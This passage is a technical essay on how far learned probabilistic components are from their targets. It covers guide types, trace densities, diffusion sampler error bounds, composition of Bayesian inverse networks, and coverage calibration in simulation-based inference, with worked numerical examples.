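| KL divergence | Infinite | The normal distribution gives the point 0 no probability |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.40 | The negative half has to move up to 0, an average of 1/√(2π) over all the mass |

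Judged by KL divergence, the unit is useless. Judged by Wasserstein distance, its outputs are off by 0.4 standard deviations on average, which may be tolerable. If harm occurs only when the output exceeds 2, the unit has no relevant error, because it gives that event exactly the right probability, about 0.023.

Adding a little Gaussian noise to the output restores a density, but the KL divergence then depends mainly on the amount of noise. The divergence of the noisy output from the normal distribution is about 2.9 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, and about 4.0 when it has a standard deviation of 0.0001. The total variation and Wasserstein distances hardly change.

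### Checking that a guide covers the model

If a model draws z from a standard normal distribution, a guide that proposes max(0, z) would never propose a negative value, even though the model can draw one. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) presents a language that rules out such mismatches before a program runs. The language guarantees absolute continuity, meaning that one distribution cannot give positive probability to a set of outcomes to which the other gives zero probability. The method checks that the guide and the model, given the observation, have the same possible traces, where a trace is a record of every random choice in a run.

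In their example, the model first draws a positive number x from a gamma distribution. If x is less than 2, it goes directly to the observation. Otherwise it also draws a number y between 0 and 1. A sound guide draws x from another gamma distribution and draws y only when x is at least 2. An unsound guide draws x from a Poisson distribution, which produces only whole numbers, and omits y when x is above 10.

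The model and guide run side by side. The guide sends the model each value it draws, and the model sends back which branch it has taken, so the two cannot take different branches. A guide type describes the permitted sequence of messages. Here the sequence is a positive number, followed either by nothing or by a number between 0 and 1. A theorem guarantees absolute continuity if both programs fit the same type. In the reported tests, the compiler inferred the types within milliseconds, and the resulting programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones in Pyro, an established probabilistic programming language.

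This works well for neural guides. Suppose a network takes the observation as input and outputs the two parameters of the guide's gamma distribution. As long as both parameters are positive, the guide has the right type whatever the network's weights are, so the guarantee holds even if the network is poorly trained.

However, this guarantee covers only which outcomes are possible. A guide that draws x above 2 once in a million runs has the right type, but a thousand runs would almost certainly miss that branch. Wang and colleagues also describe the guarantee as partial for variational inference, which needs further conditions such as differentiability.

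### Densities for traces, and estimates where they are missing

Becker and colleagues measure the density of each choice against a fixed base measure, which is counting for discrete values and length for real numbers. Every built-in distribution must have a density against its base measure, so the distribution of max(0, z) cannot be built in. A program may still draw z and return max(0, z), because the density is defined on the trace, which contains only z, and the program computes the returned value from the trace.

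Their compiler turns each model or guide into two new programs. One, `sim`, draws a trace and returns it with its density. The other, `density`, reruns the original program using the values from a given trace instead of drawing new ones, and multiplies the densities of the individual choices. They prove that this product is a density of the distribution over traces.

Traces can also mix discrete and continuous choices. Suppose half of all days are dry, so that max(0, z) is a good model of rainfall. A program can choose between wet and dry with equal probability, then draw an amount for wet days from the positive half of a normal distribution. The trace of a dry day has density 0.5, and that of a day with 1.3 units of rain has 0.5 × 0.343 = 0.171.

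A GAN can be used in a program in the same way, with its input noise as the random choice and the generator as an ordinary function. The program cannot observe the output image directly. To learn from a real photograph, it needs a noise model, such as one in which each pixel equals the generated value plus camera noise. The GAN then has the same form as the decoder of a variational autoencoder, with an exact joint density over the input noise and the photograph.

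Sometimes inference needs the density of x alone, with the hidden choice z summed out. Becker and colleagues provide a construct called `marginal` that estimates it. Suppose z is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the observed x has density 0.2 if z is 0 and 0.6 if z is 1. The exact density is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. With too many values of z to sum over, one can instead draw z from a proposal distribution r and use:

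estimate of p(x) = p(z, x) / r(z | x)

If r is a fair coin, the estimate is 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability. It averages 0.4, so it is unbiased. If r is the exact posterior, which gives z = 1 a probability of 0.75, the estimate is always 0.4. An encoder network that approximates the posterior well therefore makes the estimate less noisy, but even a poor one leaves it unbiased as long as it gives nonzero probability to every z that could have produced x.

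Importance sampling still converges to the right answer if an unbiased estimate replaces a density in the numerator of the weight. Taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate, however, generally introduces bias. With the fair coin, the logarithm of the estimate averages −1.06, while ln 0.4 is −0.92. This is why a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on the log density. Taking the reciprocal also introduces bias, with an average of 3.33 instead of 2.5. This matters for the guide's density, which is in the denominator of the weight.

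The remedy for a guide is to keep the z that produced x and use r(z | x) / p(z, x). In the example, this ratio is 5 with probability 0.25 and 1.67 with probability 0.75, which averages to the correct value, 2.5. Harik and Shazeer used the same correction for guides that make extra choices. In their example, a monkey types a million random characters, and a given text appears somewhere among them. The guide first picks a position for the text, a choice the model never makes.

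These mistakes are easy to make by hand, so Becker and colleagues' language gives random estimates a separate type with its own arithmetic. This prevents a programmer from exponentiating an estimate as if it were an ordinary number. For a core version of the language, they prove that the gradients used to train guides are unbiased under mild conditions. The full implementation adds `marginal`.

One example of `marginal` uses a model of points near the surface of a cone. Given a point's height, its other two coordinates lie near a circle. A guide that drew these coordinates independently converged to one side of the circle, even though its densities and gradients were correct. A guide with an extra hidden variable can cover more of the circle, but its density then has to be estimated.

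### How close a diffusion sampler gets to its target

Correct inference is only as good as the model, so one also needs to know how far a trained part is from the distribution it should represent. For diffusion models, several theorems bound this distance in terms of the error in the score. Li and Yan (2024), in *O(d/T) Convergence Theory for Diffusion Probabilistic Models under Minimal Assumptions*, prove one with especially weak assumptions. For data with d dimensions and a standard random sampler with N steps:

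total variation distance ≤ c d (ln N)³ / N + c ε √(ln N)

The first term is the error from taking a finite number of steps. The second comes from error in the learned score, whose mean squared error, averaged over the noise levels and real data with noise added, is ε². The constant c does not depend on the data. The theorem requires a particular schedule of noise levels and step coefficients, and it requires the average size of a data point to be at most polynomial in N.

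The target is the data with a tiny amount of noise added, which gives it a density. In *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022) explain that without this noise, when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the sampler's outputs almost never land exactly on that surface. The total variation distance is then 1 however good the network is, so for such data they bound the Wasserstein distance instead.

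The score only has to be accurate on average over noised real data, and anyone with real data can generate test inputs by adding noise to it.

The bound is very weak numerically, though. For a small colour image of 12,288 numbers, the first term falls below 1 only after about 70 million steps, even if c is 1. Li and Yan improve the bound by choosing coefficients that replace d with the intrinsic dimension of the data. But *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (Xun and Price, 2026) proves that in the worst case, any sampler that has only approximate scores must query them roughly √d times, even to get the total variation distance below 0.99. The hard case is a mixture of many Gaussians at random corners of a cube, where the score reveals the corners only at certain noise levels, which the sampler has to find. Practical samplers often use only a handful of steps, so their good results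 must depend on real data being easier than this.

The newest bound, from November 2026, concerns how score errors accumulate. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, set aside the error from finite steps and study a sampler that runs in continuous time for a duration T. Up to a constant factor, the total variation distance between its output and the data distribution p is at most:

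e^(−T) √KL(p ‖ N(0, I)) + ε √(1 + ln(1 + C)) + ε² T

The first term arises because the sampler starts from pure noise rather than very noisy data. Earlier bounds had ε√T in place of the other two terms. They came from comparing the whole paths of the true and learned processes, which counts early errors that later steps would remove.

C is the Poincaré constant of the data distribution, the largest ratio between the variance of a function and its mean squared slope. It is 1 for a standard normal distribution and can be very large for data in well-separated clusters. If T is 14, the old factor √T is 3.7, while the new factor is 1.3 for C = 1 and 3.8 for C = 1,000,000. So the improvement is modest and disappears for strongly clustered data. The theorem also assumes that the score error is at most ε² at every noise level, that the data have a smooth, positive density, and that the true and learned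 scores are Lipschitz, meaning that their rates of change are bounded.

Giapitzakis and colleagues show that the bound cannot be improved much. In high enough dimension, they construct pairs of distributions that are about ε√(ln C) apart in total variation, even though the same learned score is accurate to within ε for both. A sampler that uses only this score produces the same output distribution in either case, so it cannot match both.

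For clustered data, they prove separately that if a quantity has the same average in every cluster, the sampler estimates it well even when C is huge. This result does not cover the proportions of the clusters. A generator of road scenes could therefore produce convincing images but show pedestrians too rarely, and a proof about collisions would need that proportion to be right. They cite experiments in which diffusion models produced image categories in the wrong proportions.

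Using any of these theorems requires knowing ε. The training loss measures how well the network predicts the added noise, and it equals the score error plus a constant that depends on the unknown data distribution, so ε cannot be calculated from the loss alone. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) describes such guarantees as conditional on reaching a specified score accuracy. They also apply to the random sampler, whereas the usual density calculation uses the deterministic one, which has a weaker guarantee. Li and Yan cite a counterexample in which a small mean squared score error is not enough to make the deterministic sampler accurate in total variation.

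### What the Markov-category account of language models proves

Language models give exact probabilities, so they avoid both missing densities and step errors. But their average training loss, too, is the sum of an error and an unknown constant. The error is the average KL divergence between the true and predicted next-token distributions, and the constant is the entropy of the data, which is the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect predictions.

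*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* restates this identity using Markov kernels and acknowledges that it is well known. It also uses the copying test for randomness to express entropy as the KL divergence between copying one result and running the map twice. For the icy road, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this gives 0.7 ln(0.7/0.49) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.09) = 0.61, which is the usual Shannon entropy. The definition works poorly for image generators, because it is generally infinite for continuous outputs. Another quantity, the "information surplus", is the information a hidden state contains about later tokens once the next one is known. It comes from the standard chain rule for mutual information and helps to explain how some systems can draft several tokens at once.

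Two of the paper's theorems go beyond notation. In one, as the average KL divergence goes to zero, the average entropy of the model's predictions approaches that of the data. A model that fits perfectly in the limit therefore learns how uncertain the next token is as well as which one is most likely. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly. It also assumes, without proving it, that training approaches zero error.

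The second theorem describes how training arranges the hidden states. It uses canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method, to relate their main directions of variation to similarities between the predictions. However, it applies to a quadratic upper bound on the loss, with the hidden states rescaled to a standard variance. The bound equals the loss only in degenerate cases, and the paper warns against treating the two as equivalent.

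For a world model, the older identity is more directly useful. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.70 and the entropy of the data is 0.61. The average KL divergence is then 0.09, and by Pinsker's inequality the average total variation distance is at most 0.21. If the entropy is unknown, as it is for English text, we know only that it is nonnegative, and the bound rises to 0.59.

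## Joining inference networks together

Guides and encoders run a model backwards, from an observation to its possible causes. When a model has several stages, we can train a separate network to invert each stage and then join the networks. In the road model, f maps the weather to the state of the road, and g maps the state of the road to the stopping distance. Given a long stopping distance, one network would infer the state of the road, and another would infer the weather from that state. This works only if we train each network with the right prior.

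### An inverse belongs to a map and a prior

The exact backward map is the Bayesian inverse. For a stochastic map c and a prior π over its inputs, it is:

c†_π(x | y) = c(y | x) π(x) / Σ_x′ c(y | x′) π(x′)

Suppose a medical test detects 90% of cases of a disease and gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. If half the population has the disease, the probability of disease after a positive result is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. If 1% has it, the probability is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 0.083. The test is the same stochastic map in both populations, but its inverse is different.

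An amortized inference network learns to approximately infer causes from observations by training on simulated pairs of the two, with the causes drawn from a training prior. For example, a network that infers whether someone has a disease from a test result, trained with a prior of 0.5, might output a probability of 0.90 after a positive result. It still outputs 0.90 inside a model where only 1% of people have the disease, because its only input is the test result.

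Zhao, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *Spectra*, give the example of gravitational-wave astronomy, where assumptions about the masses and spins of black holes change the inferred properties of a source. Retraining the network for each new prior would take more simulations and lose much of the benefit of training it once.

For the medical test, it is easy to correct the output by multiplying each probability by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescaling. The two products are 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 1.98 = 0.198, so the 0.9 becomes 0.018 / 0.216 = 0.083. If the network produces samples, one can weight them by the same ratio, but this works badly when few samples fall where the new posterior is concentrated.

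*PriorGuide* (Yang, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an approximation to build the ratio into the denoising steps of a trained diffusion model. The new prior must lie where the training prior has reasonable probability, since the network has learned little about other regions. The paper also describes networks that take the prior as an extra input, for example as a histogram or a mixture of Gaussians. These networks can only accept priors in the format they were trained on.

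Zhao and colleagues found a correction that needs no approximation for some changes of prior. It applies when the ratio of the new prior to the old is proportional to exp(aθ − κθ²/2), where θ is the unknown quantity. Changing from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 to one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 gives a = 3 and κ = 0.99. At a noisy value u with noise variance τ, the new score is:

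s_new(u, τ) = (a − κu) / D + (1/D) s_old((u + τa) / D, τ / D), where D = 1 + κτ

The sampler evaluates the old network's score at a shifted point and a different noise level, then adjusts the result. This works because multiplying a Gaussian by such a ratio gives another Gaussian. D must be positive, which limits the noise level when κ is negative. With several unknowns, the formula allows any linear term, but κ must be the same in every direction. Mixtures of these ratios cover more priors but require estimating a weight for each component.

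On six benchmark problems, Zhao and colleagues report accurate results even for large changes of prior, with sampling 2.4 to 3.2 times faster than a strengthened version of PriorGuide. But the formula is exact only if the score is exact, so any error in the trained network carries over to the new posterior.

### Inverting a chain

Suppose π is the prior over the weather. Exact inverses compose as follows:

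(g ∘ f)†_π = f†_π ∘ g†_(f∘π)

The distribution f∘π is the weather prior π pushed through f, which gives the probabilities of icy and dry roads before anyone sees the car stop. We first invert g under f∘π, then f under π. *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (Smithe, 2020) proved this in general, for discrete and continuous states.

For finite tables the proof is short. If x is the weather, y the road and z the stop, then:

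P(x | z) = Σ_y P(x | y) P(y | z)

This holds because the stopping distance gives no further information about the weather once the state of the road is known. If frost also hardened the tyres, the weather network would need the stopping distance as an extra input.

With a prior probability of frost of 0.2, the road is icy with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. After a long stop, the probability of ice is 0.176 / 0.215 = 0.819. The probability of frost is 0.636 given an icy road and 0.077 given a dry one, so the chain gives a probability of frost of 0.819 × 0.636 + 0.181 × 0.077 = 0.535. Inverting the whole model at once gives the same answer, 0.115 / 0.215 = 0.535.

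| Prior probability of frost | Icy road, before the stop | Icy road, after a long stop | Frost, after a long stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.106 | 0.65 | 0.044 |

The "icy road, after a long stop" column shows the output of the inverse of g. It falls from 0.82 to 0.65 when frost becomes rare, even though g stays the same. So a network that inverts g correctly in one model can become wrong when someone replaces an earlier part of that model. This makes inverse networks less reusable than forward ones.

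The corrections for a new prior could help, but they need the ratio of the new prior to the old. Here the new prior is f∘π, and if f is a neural sampler, its density may be unavailable.

### Bayesian lenses

A Bayesian lens pairs a forward map with a function that takes a prior and returns a backward map. When two lenses are joined, the prior travels forwards through the model, so that each stage receives the right one. The observation then travels backwards through the resulting inverses. *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe, 2023) compares this to backpropagation, where the backward step at each layer also depends on a value from the forward pass.

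The definition does not require the backward map to be correct, so a lens can contain an exact inverse, a trained network or a function that ignores the observation. Braithwaite and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the same notation can then cover approximate inference.

Bayes' rule would divide by zero for an observation that has probability zero under the model, so an exact inverse can return anything for it, and the composition theorem holds only up to differences on such observations. Braithwaite and colleagues also define a version of lenses whose inverses accept only possible observations. A trained network has no such restriction and will output a distribution over causes even for an image that the model could never have produced. Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, notes that an exact inverse may not exist at all for general measurable spaces.

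Putting inverses side by side can also lose information. Suppose two neighbouring roads are always both icy or both dry, with equal probability, and each has an ice sensor that is right 90% of the time. If road A's sensor indicates ice and road B's indicates a dry road, then by symmetry the exact posterior is 0.5 for both icy and 0.5 for both dry. Separate inverses each use only their own road's prior, so together they assign probability 0.81 to an impossible state, A icy and B dry. Smithe and Perin (2025), in *AutoBayes*, point out this loss in their own framework.

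A similar problem arises when several causes share an effect. Worn brakes and frost may be independent beforehand, but after a long stop, finding worn brakes makes frost less likely. Two networks that infer these causes separately from the stopping distance cannot represent this dependence. *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* (2017) finds that most earlier methods for designing inverse networks reversed the order of the random choices and generally built in false independence assumptions of this kind. It gives a method for avoiding them.

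### How the errors of learned inverses combine

Now replace the exact inverses p(y | z) and p(x | y) with learned ones, q(y | z) and q(x | y). For an observed stop z, the KL divergence between the learned and exact distributions over both road and weather is:

KL(q(x, y | z) ‖ p(x, y | z)) = Σ_x,y q(y | z) q(x | y) [ln(q(y | z) / p(y | z)) + ln(q(x | y) / p(x | y))]

The logarithm of the product has split into two terms. In the term about the road, the weather sums out. The other is a KL divergence for each state of the road, averaged over q(y | z). This gives the chain rule:

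total error = KL(q(y | z) ‖ p(y | z)) + E_(y∼q(y|z)) [KL(q(x | y) ‖ p(x | y))]

The total error is the error on the intermediate state plus the expected error on the causes. The expectation is over the intermediate states that the learned network proposes.

In the model with a frost prior of 0.2, suppose that after a long stop the road network gives ice a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.819, an error of 0.026. Given ice, the weather network gives frost a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.636, an error of 0.039, and it is exact for dry roads. The total error is 0.026 + 0.9 × 0.039 = 0.061, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most 0.17.

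If we care only about the weather, we can discard the road. The learned probability of frost is then 0.458 instead of 0.535, and the KL divergence is 0.012, below 0.061. Discarding a variable never increases the divergence, so the chain rule gives an upper bound on the divergence for the causes alone.

*Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (Smithe, 2023) shows that the equality holds if composition keeps a copy of the intermediate variable instead of summing over it. *String Diagrams with Factorized Densities* (Sennesh and van de Meent, 2023) makes a similar change for probabilistic programs by using a category whose maps carry the joint density of all their internal random choices. This brings string diagrams closer to the traces that inference algorithms use.

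### Why training errors do not settle the matter

The weather network learns from roads that f produces, so its training error is an average over those roads. The chain rule instead averages over the roads that the learned road network proposes after a particular stop.

Suppose the model has a third road state, flooded, which occurs once in 10,000 simulated nights. If the weather network's KL error on flooded roads is 5, that adds only 0.0005 to its average error in training. But if the road network wrongly proposes a flooded road 10% of the time after some observation, the weather network's error adds 0.5 to the total error for that observation.

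If the weather network's error, measured by KL divergence, never exceeded M, then for any given stop, averaging that error over the learned road distribution instead of the exact one could add at most M times the total variation distance between the two distributions. However, KL divergence has no upper bound in general, so such an M may not exist.

The direction of the divergence also matters, because the chain rule above uses KL(q ‖ p), while networks that learn from simulated pairs usually reduce KL(p ‖ q) by maximising the probability of the true cause. If a network gives a probability of 0.001 to a cause that the exact inverse rules out, and is otherwise right, KL(p ‖ q) is about 0.001 but KL(q ‖ p) is infinite.

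The chain rule also has a version for KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the exact distribution of the road. If we also average over all the stops that the model generates, the roads have the same distribution as in training, so the training errors of the two networks add. This works only if each network was trained with the right prior. We still don't know how large the error is for one particular stop, or for real stops if the model is wrong. As with language models, the training loss also includes an unknown entropy.

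Errors do build up in practice. *Compositional amortized inference for large-scale hierarchical Bayesian models* (2025) studies models in which many groups of data share some parameters, for example when patients are grouped by hospital. Its diffusion method trains on single groups and combines the resulting scores. The paper attributes instability in this kind of inference to compounding approximation errors, and introduces an estimator that damps them and stays stable with more than 250,000 groups. This stability does not bound the distance to the exact posterior.

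### Statistical games, loss models and AutoBayes

A statistical game is a Bayesian lens with a loss attached. *Polynomial Life* (Smithe, 2022) defines the loss for Bayesian inference as the divergence between the approximate and exact inverses, averaged over the observations supplied by the surroundings. Smithe's 2023 version gives a loss for each prior and each observation.

A loss model assigns a loss to every lens in some collection and relates the loss of a chain to the losses of its parts. Smithe calls it strict if combining the losses of the parts gives exactly the loss of the chain, and lax if the two can differ. By the chain rule, KL divergence is strict when composition keeps the intermediate variables. The negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly a model predicts an observation, is lax.

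In the road model, a long stop has probability 0.215, so its negative log-likelihood is 1.54. Combining the losses of the parts adds a term for the probability of the inferred road. With exact inverses, this term averages 1.28, which raises the total to 2.82.

The free energy, which is the negative of the ELBO, has the same defect in this version because it is the KL divergence plus the negative log-likelihood. Smithe and Perin fix this by splitting the free energy into an energy and an entropy. Each stage contributes the negative log probability of its own forward step, and the prior contributes its own term once:

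energy = −ln π(x) − ln f(y | x) − ln g(z | y)

Energies add, while entropies follow the same rule as the KL divergence, averaging over the intermediate states that the learned network proposes. Smithe and Perin prove that the resulting free energy also obeys a chain rule. A program could therefore assemble the loss for a large model from the model's parts, whereas researchers now often derive it by hand.

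AutoBayes is a mathematical framework, and Smithe and Perin left its implementation for future work. They acknowledge that pushing a prior forward can take as much computation as exact inference, so an implementation would have to approximate the priors as well as the inverses. It would also have to account for two effects that local gradients miss. Changing the weights of f changes the prior that the inverse of g receives, and changing the inverse of g changes the roads that the inverse of f receives.

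None of this work provides a useful numerical error bound for a trained network. The KL chain rule relates errors that can only be calculated from the exact inverses. The free energy can be estimated, but it exceeds the error by −ln p(z). For the learned inverses above, the free energy is 1.60 and −ln p(z) is 1.54, so the error is 0.06. In a large model, p(z) is usually too hard to compute. If observations are discrete, −ln p(z) is at least zero, so the error is still known to be at most 1.60, but this only bounds the total variation distance by 0.89. With continuous observations, −ln p(z) can be negative, so the free energy is not guaranteed to bound the error.

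### String diagrams that run

Some software turns string diagrams into working generative models. *DisCoPy* (2023) describes a Python library that stores diagrams as data and can evaluate them as probabilistic programs or neural networks. DisCoPyro combines this library with Pyro to learn both the diagram and the networks inside it.

*Learning a Deep Generative Model like a Program* (Sennesh, 2020) introduced the method. The user supplies a set of decoder networks, each with a fixed input and output size. These networks are the edges of a graph whose nodes are sizes. A random walk through the graph, ending at the size of an image, selects a chain of networks in which each output size always matches the next input size. Each network also has a trainable inverse, and the software joins the inverses in the opposite order to infer the hidden variables behind an image. Training adjusts the networks,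 their inverses and the probabilities of the random walk to raise the ELBO.

Sennesh, Xu and Maruyama (2023), in *Computing with Categories in Machine Learning*, tested a later version on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. This version's estimated log evidence was −0.015 per pixel, against −0.035 for the best of four earlier models. The comparison is rough because that model used larger images and no standard deviations were available for the earlier results. The score measures how well the whole model fits the images, so it does not isolate the error of the inverses.

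In Sennesh's design, the inverse of a part takes the part's output but no prior. This is reasonable for one fixed diagram, where the preceding parts always supply the same prior and joint training can fit the inverse to that prior. But DisCoPyro uses the same part in many diagrams. The composition theorem then generally requires a different inverse in each, so the single trained inverse has to be a compromise among them.

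## Whether inference networks' stated uncertainty can be trusted

Researchers use simulation-based inference to work out which settings of a scientific simulator could have produced an observation. For example, an epidemic simulator takes an infection rate and produces case counts, and a researcher wants to infer the infection rate from real case counts. Most such simulators can generate samples but not compute their probability density, so researchers train amortized inference networks on simulator runs. A network's output includes its uncertainty, such as a range that should contain the infection rate with 95% probability. A proof about hospital capacity could rely on that range only if the 95% figure is correct.

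### How the networks learn

The most direct method, neural posterior estimation, repeats three steps:

1. Draw parameters θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θ to get data x.
3. Give x to the network, which outputs a distribution q(θ | x), and adjust its weights to raise ln q at the θ from step 1.

With unlimited simulations, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, q would equal the posterior. In practice, researchers have none of these.

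Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier instead. It learns to distinguish matching pairs of θ and x from pairs in which θ and x have nothing to do with each other. If the best possible classifier gives a pair a probability d of matching, then:

d / (1 − d) = p(x | θ) / p(x)

Multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. If d is 0.8, the data make θ four times as probable as before.

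Sequential methods need fewer simulations because they concentrate on one observation. They work in rounds, and each round draws its parameters from the previous round's posterior. The result is valid only for that observation.

### The first large test of coverage

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) started the debate about whether these posteriors are reliable in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*. They measured expected coverage by drawing parameters from the prior, simulating data from them, and counting how often the network's 95% credible region contained those parameters. This region is the smallest set of parameter values to which the network gives a total probability of 0.95. If it contains the parameters less than 95% of the time, the network is overconfident. Otherwise, they call the network conservative.

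They tested the two methods above, along with three sequential methods and two versions of approximate Bayesian computation, an older technique that keeps the parameters whose simulated data are close to the observation. The seven test problems included a queue, an epidemic on a grid, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. The number of simulation runs ranged from 1,024 to 131,072.

An amortized network can process new test data immediately, so each one was tested on at least 5,000 cases. The other methods had to start again for every test observation, so they were tested on 300. Even so, each of them took about 2,800 CPU days, compared with 200 for an amortized method, and they required too much computation for the two astronomy problems. With 300 cases, the measured coverage at the 95% level has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so small shortfalls could be due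 to chance.

Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Coverage tended to fall furthest below the stated levels when simulations were scarce, especially for the non-amortized methods, even though the sequential ones are meant to need fewer simulations. Overconfidence sometimes persisted even with many simulations. Hermans and colleagues suggest that if an early round of a sequential method wrongly rules out some parameter values, later rounds rarely simulate them, so the error can grow.

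Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average. The averaged posterior is wider where the networks disagree. But some of these ensembles were still overconfident, and training each network on a different random resample of the data did not always help.

### Whether wider is safer

Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists need conservative posteriors more than exact ones. A credible region that excludes the true value can send research in the wrong direction, whereas one that is too large only fails to exclude some wrong values.

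This argument does not apply directly to proofs about harm. Suppose hospitals overflow if the infection rate is above some threshold, and the exact posterior is a normal distribution that gives a probability of 0.01 that the rate is above it. Doubling the standard deviation raises that probability to 0.12, which is a cautious error. But if the exact probability is 0.90, doubling the standard deviation lowers it to 0.74, so the conservative posterior understates the danger.

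Delaunoy (2024) points out in the thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* that whether a network is conservative also depends on the scale used for the parameter. If θ has a standard normal posterior, its smallest 95% region runs from about −1.95 to 1.95. Exponentiating those endpoints gives 0.14 and 7.02, but the smallest 95% region for exp(θ) runs from 0.03 to 5.23. A network can therefore be conservative about an infection rate and overconfident about its logarithm.

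### Simulation-based calibration and its blind spot

Simulation-based calibration is a related test that needs only samples from the network:

1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate data x* with it.
3. Draw, say, 100 samples from q(θ | x*).
4. Count how many of the samples are smaller than θ*.

If the network is exact, θ* is one more draw from the same distribution as the samples, so every rank from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the histogram of ranks over many repetitions should be flat. If the network is overconfident, θ* often lies outside the range of the samples, and the ranks cluster near 0 and 100. With several parameters, the tester must first reduce them to a single number. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi et al., 2023) shows that using the network's own density as this number gives the coverage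 test. The ranks are then uniform exactly when the coverage is right at every level.

Delaunoy ran the test on a simulator of a falling feather, with four kinds of network trained on the same 10,000 simulations. With 1,000 test cases, three of the four failed at the 1% level. The p-value was 0.000033 for neural posterior estimation and just under 0.01 for two others, while neural ratio estimation passed with 0.22. Yet the neural posterior estimation network was closer to the exact posterior, as measured by average KL divergence, than the neural ratio estimation network. A p-value indicates how strong the evidence is that a network is not exact, but not how large its error is.

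The test also cannot detect a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior, because θ* and the samples then all come from the prior. Suppose θ has a standard normal prior and x is θ plus standard normal noise. The exact posterior then has mean x/2 and variance 1/2. The table compares this posterior with the outputs of two faulty networks.

| Network's output | Coverage of the 95% region | Average log density at the true value |
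|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 95% | −1.07 |
| Prior, whatever the data | 95% | −1.42 |
| Right mean, half the right standard deviation | 67% | −1.88 |

The coverage test detects the overconfident network but not the useless one. The average log density distinguishes all three, but its value for the exact posterior is usually unknown, so it can only rank networks against each other.

One remedy is to rank the values by a quantity that depends on the data, such as their distance from x in this example. The true value is usually closer to x than draws from the prior are, so the network that returns the prior would fail. TARP ranks values by their distance from a random reference point, and Delaunoy reports a theorem that only the exact posterior passes in the limit. The theorem requires reference points that can depend on the data, because a network that returns the prior still passes if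 they do not.

Coverage is also an average over all simulated data. If one simulated epidemic in twenty were severe, a network would pass the coverage check at the 95% level even if its 95% regions missed the true infection rate in every severe epidemic, as long as they contained it in every mild one.

### Training networks to be less confident

Several groups have responded by changing how the networks learn. Delaunoy's thesis develops balancing, a penalty that takes little compute and pushes a network towards wider posteriors. The balanced networks were often either nearly calibrated or underconfident.

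Falkiewicz and colleagues penalise poor coverage directly. For each batch of N training pairs, they calculate the ranks, scale them to lie between 0 and 1, and sort them. If r_i is the i-th smallest, the penalty is:

(1/N) Σ_i (i/N − r_i)²

The penalty is small if the ranks are evenly spread. A one-sided version penalises only overconfidence. A network that returns the prior also minimises the penalty, so the penalty is added to the usual loss rather than replacing it.

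Falkiewicz and colleagues tested the one-sided version on six of the benchmark problems. Ratio networks became conservative at almost every simulation budget, with the main exception of one toy problem at 1,024 simulations. Their average log density stayed close to that of ordinary training and was usually better than with balancing. The posterior networks remained overconfident on the gravitational-wave problem at every budget, though Falkiewicz and colleagues expect a larger penalty to fix this. Training took about twice as long on a graphics processor. The method needs the network's density, so it does not yet work for networks that only provide samples, such as GANs and diffusion models.

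Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, address the case where simulations are scarce and many settings of the network's weights fit them equally well but give different posteriors. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the resulting posteriors. They choose its starting distribution so that, before any training, the average is the prior over θ. The prior passes the calibration test even though it is uninformative, so the network starts out calibrated. It becomes more confident only as simulations accumulate.

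The paper reports conservative posteriors from as few as about ten simulations. Delaunoy's thesis describes the same results more cautiously because some networks were still slightly overconfident. In a cosmology test where each simulation took roughly 800 CPU hours, a few hundred simulations were enough for calibrated and informative posteriors, but only when the starting distribution had 1% of its normal weight. That setting sometimes produced overconfidence on other problems. At full weight, the method can need orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary network to become equally informative.

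One can also correct the regions after training. In the normal example above, the overconfident network's 99.99% region contains the true value 95% of the time, so one can report it as the 95% region. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of test simulations, but only on average over simulated data. Delaunoy cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual observation when there are as many possible observations as real numbers. The thesis concludes that it may be unrealistic to expect approximate inference to refute a scientific model definitively.

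### Correcting the answer for one observation

If the likelihood p(x | θ) can be computed, there is a way to check and correct the posterior for a particular observation. The network serves as the guide in importance sampling, and each draw θ_i from q(θ | x) gets the weight:

w_i = p(θ_i) p(x | θ_i) / q(θ_i | x)

As long as the network's distribution covers the whole posterior, the weighted draws converge to the posterior, and the network's errors affect only how many draws one needs.

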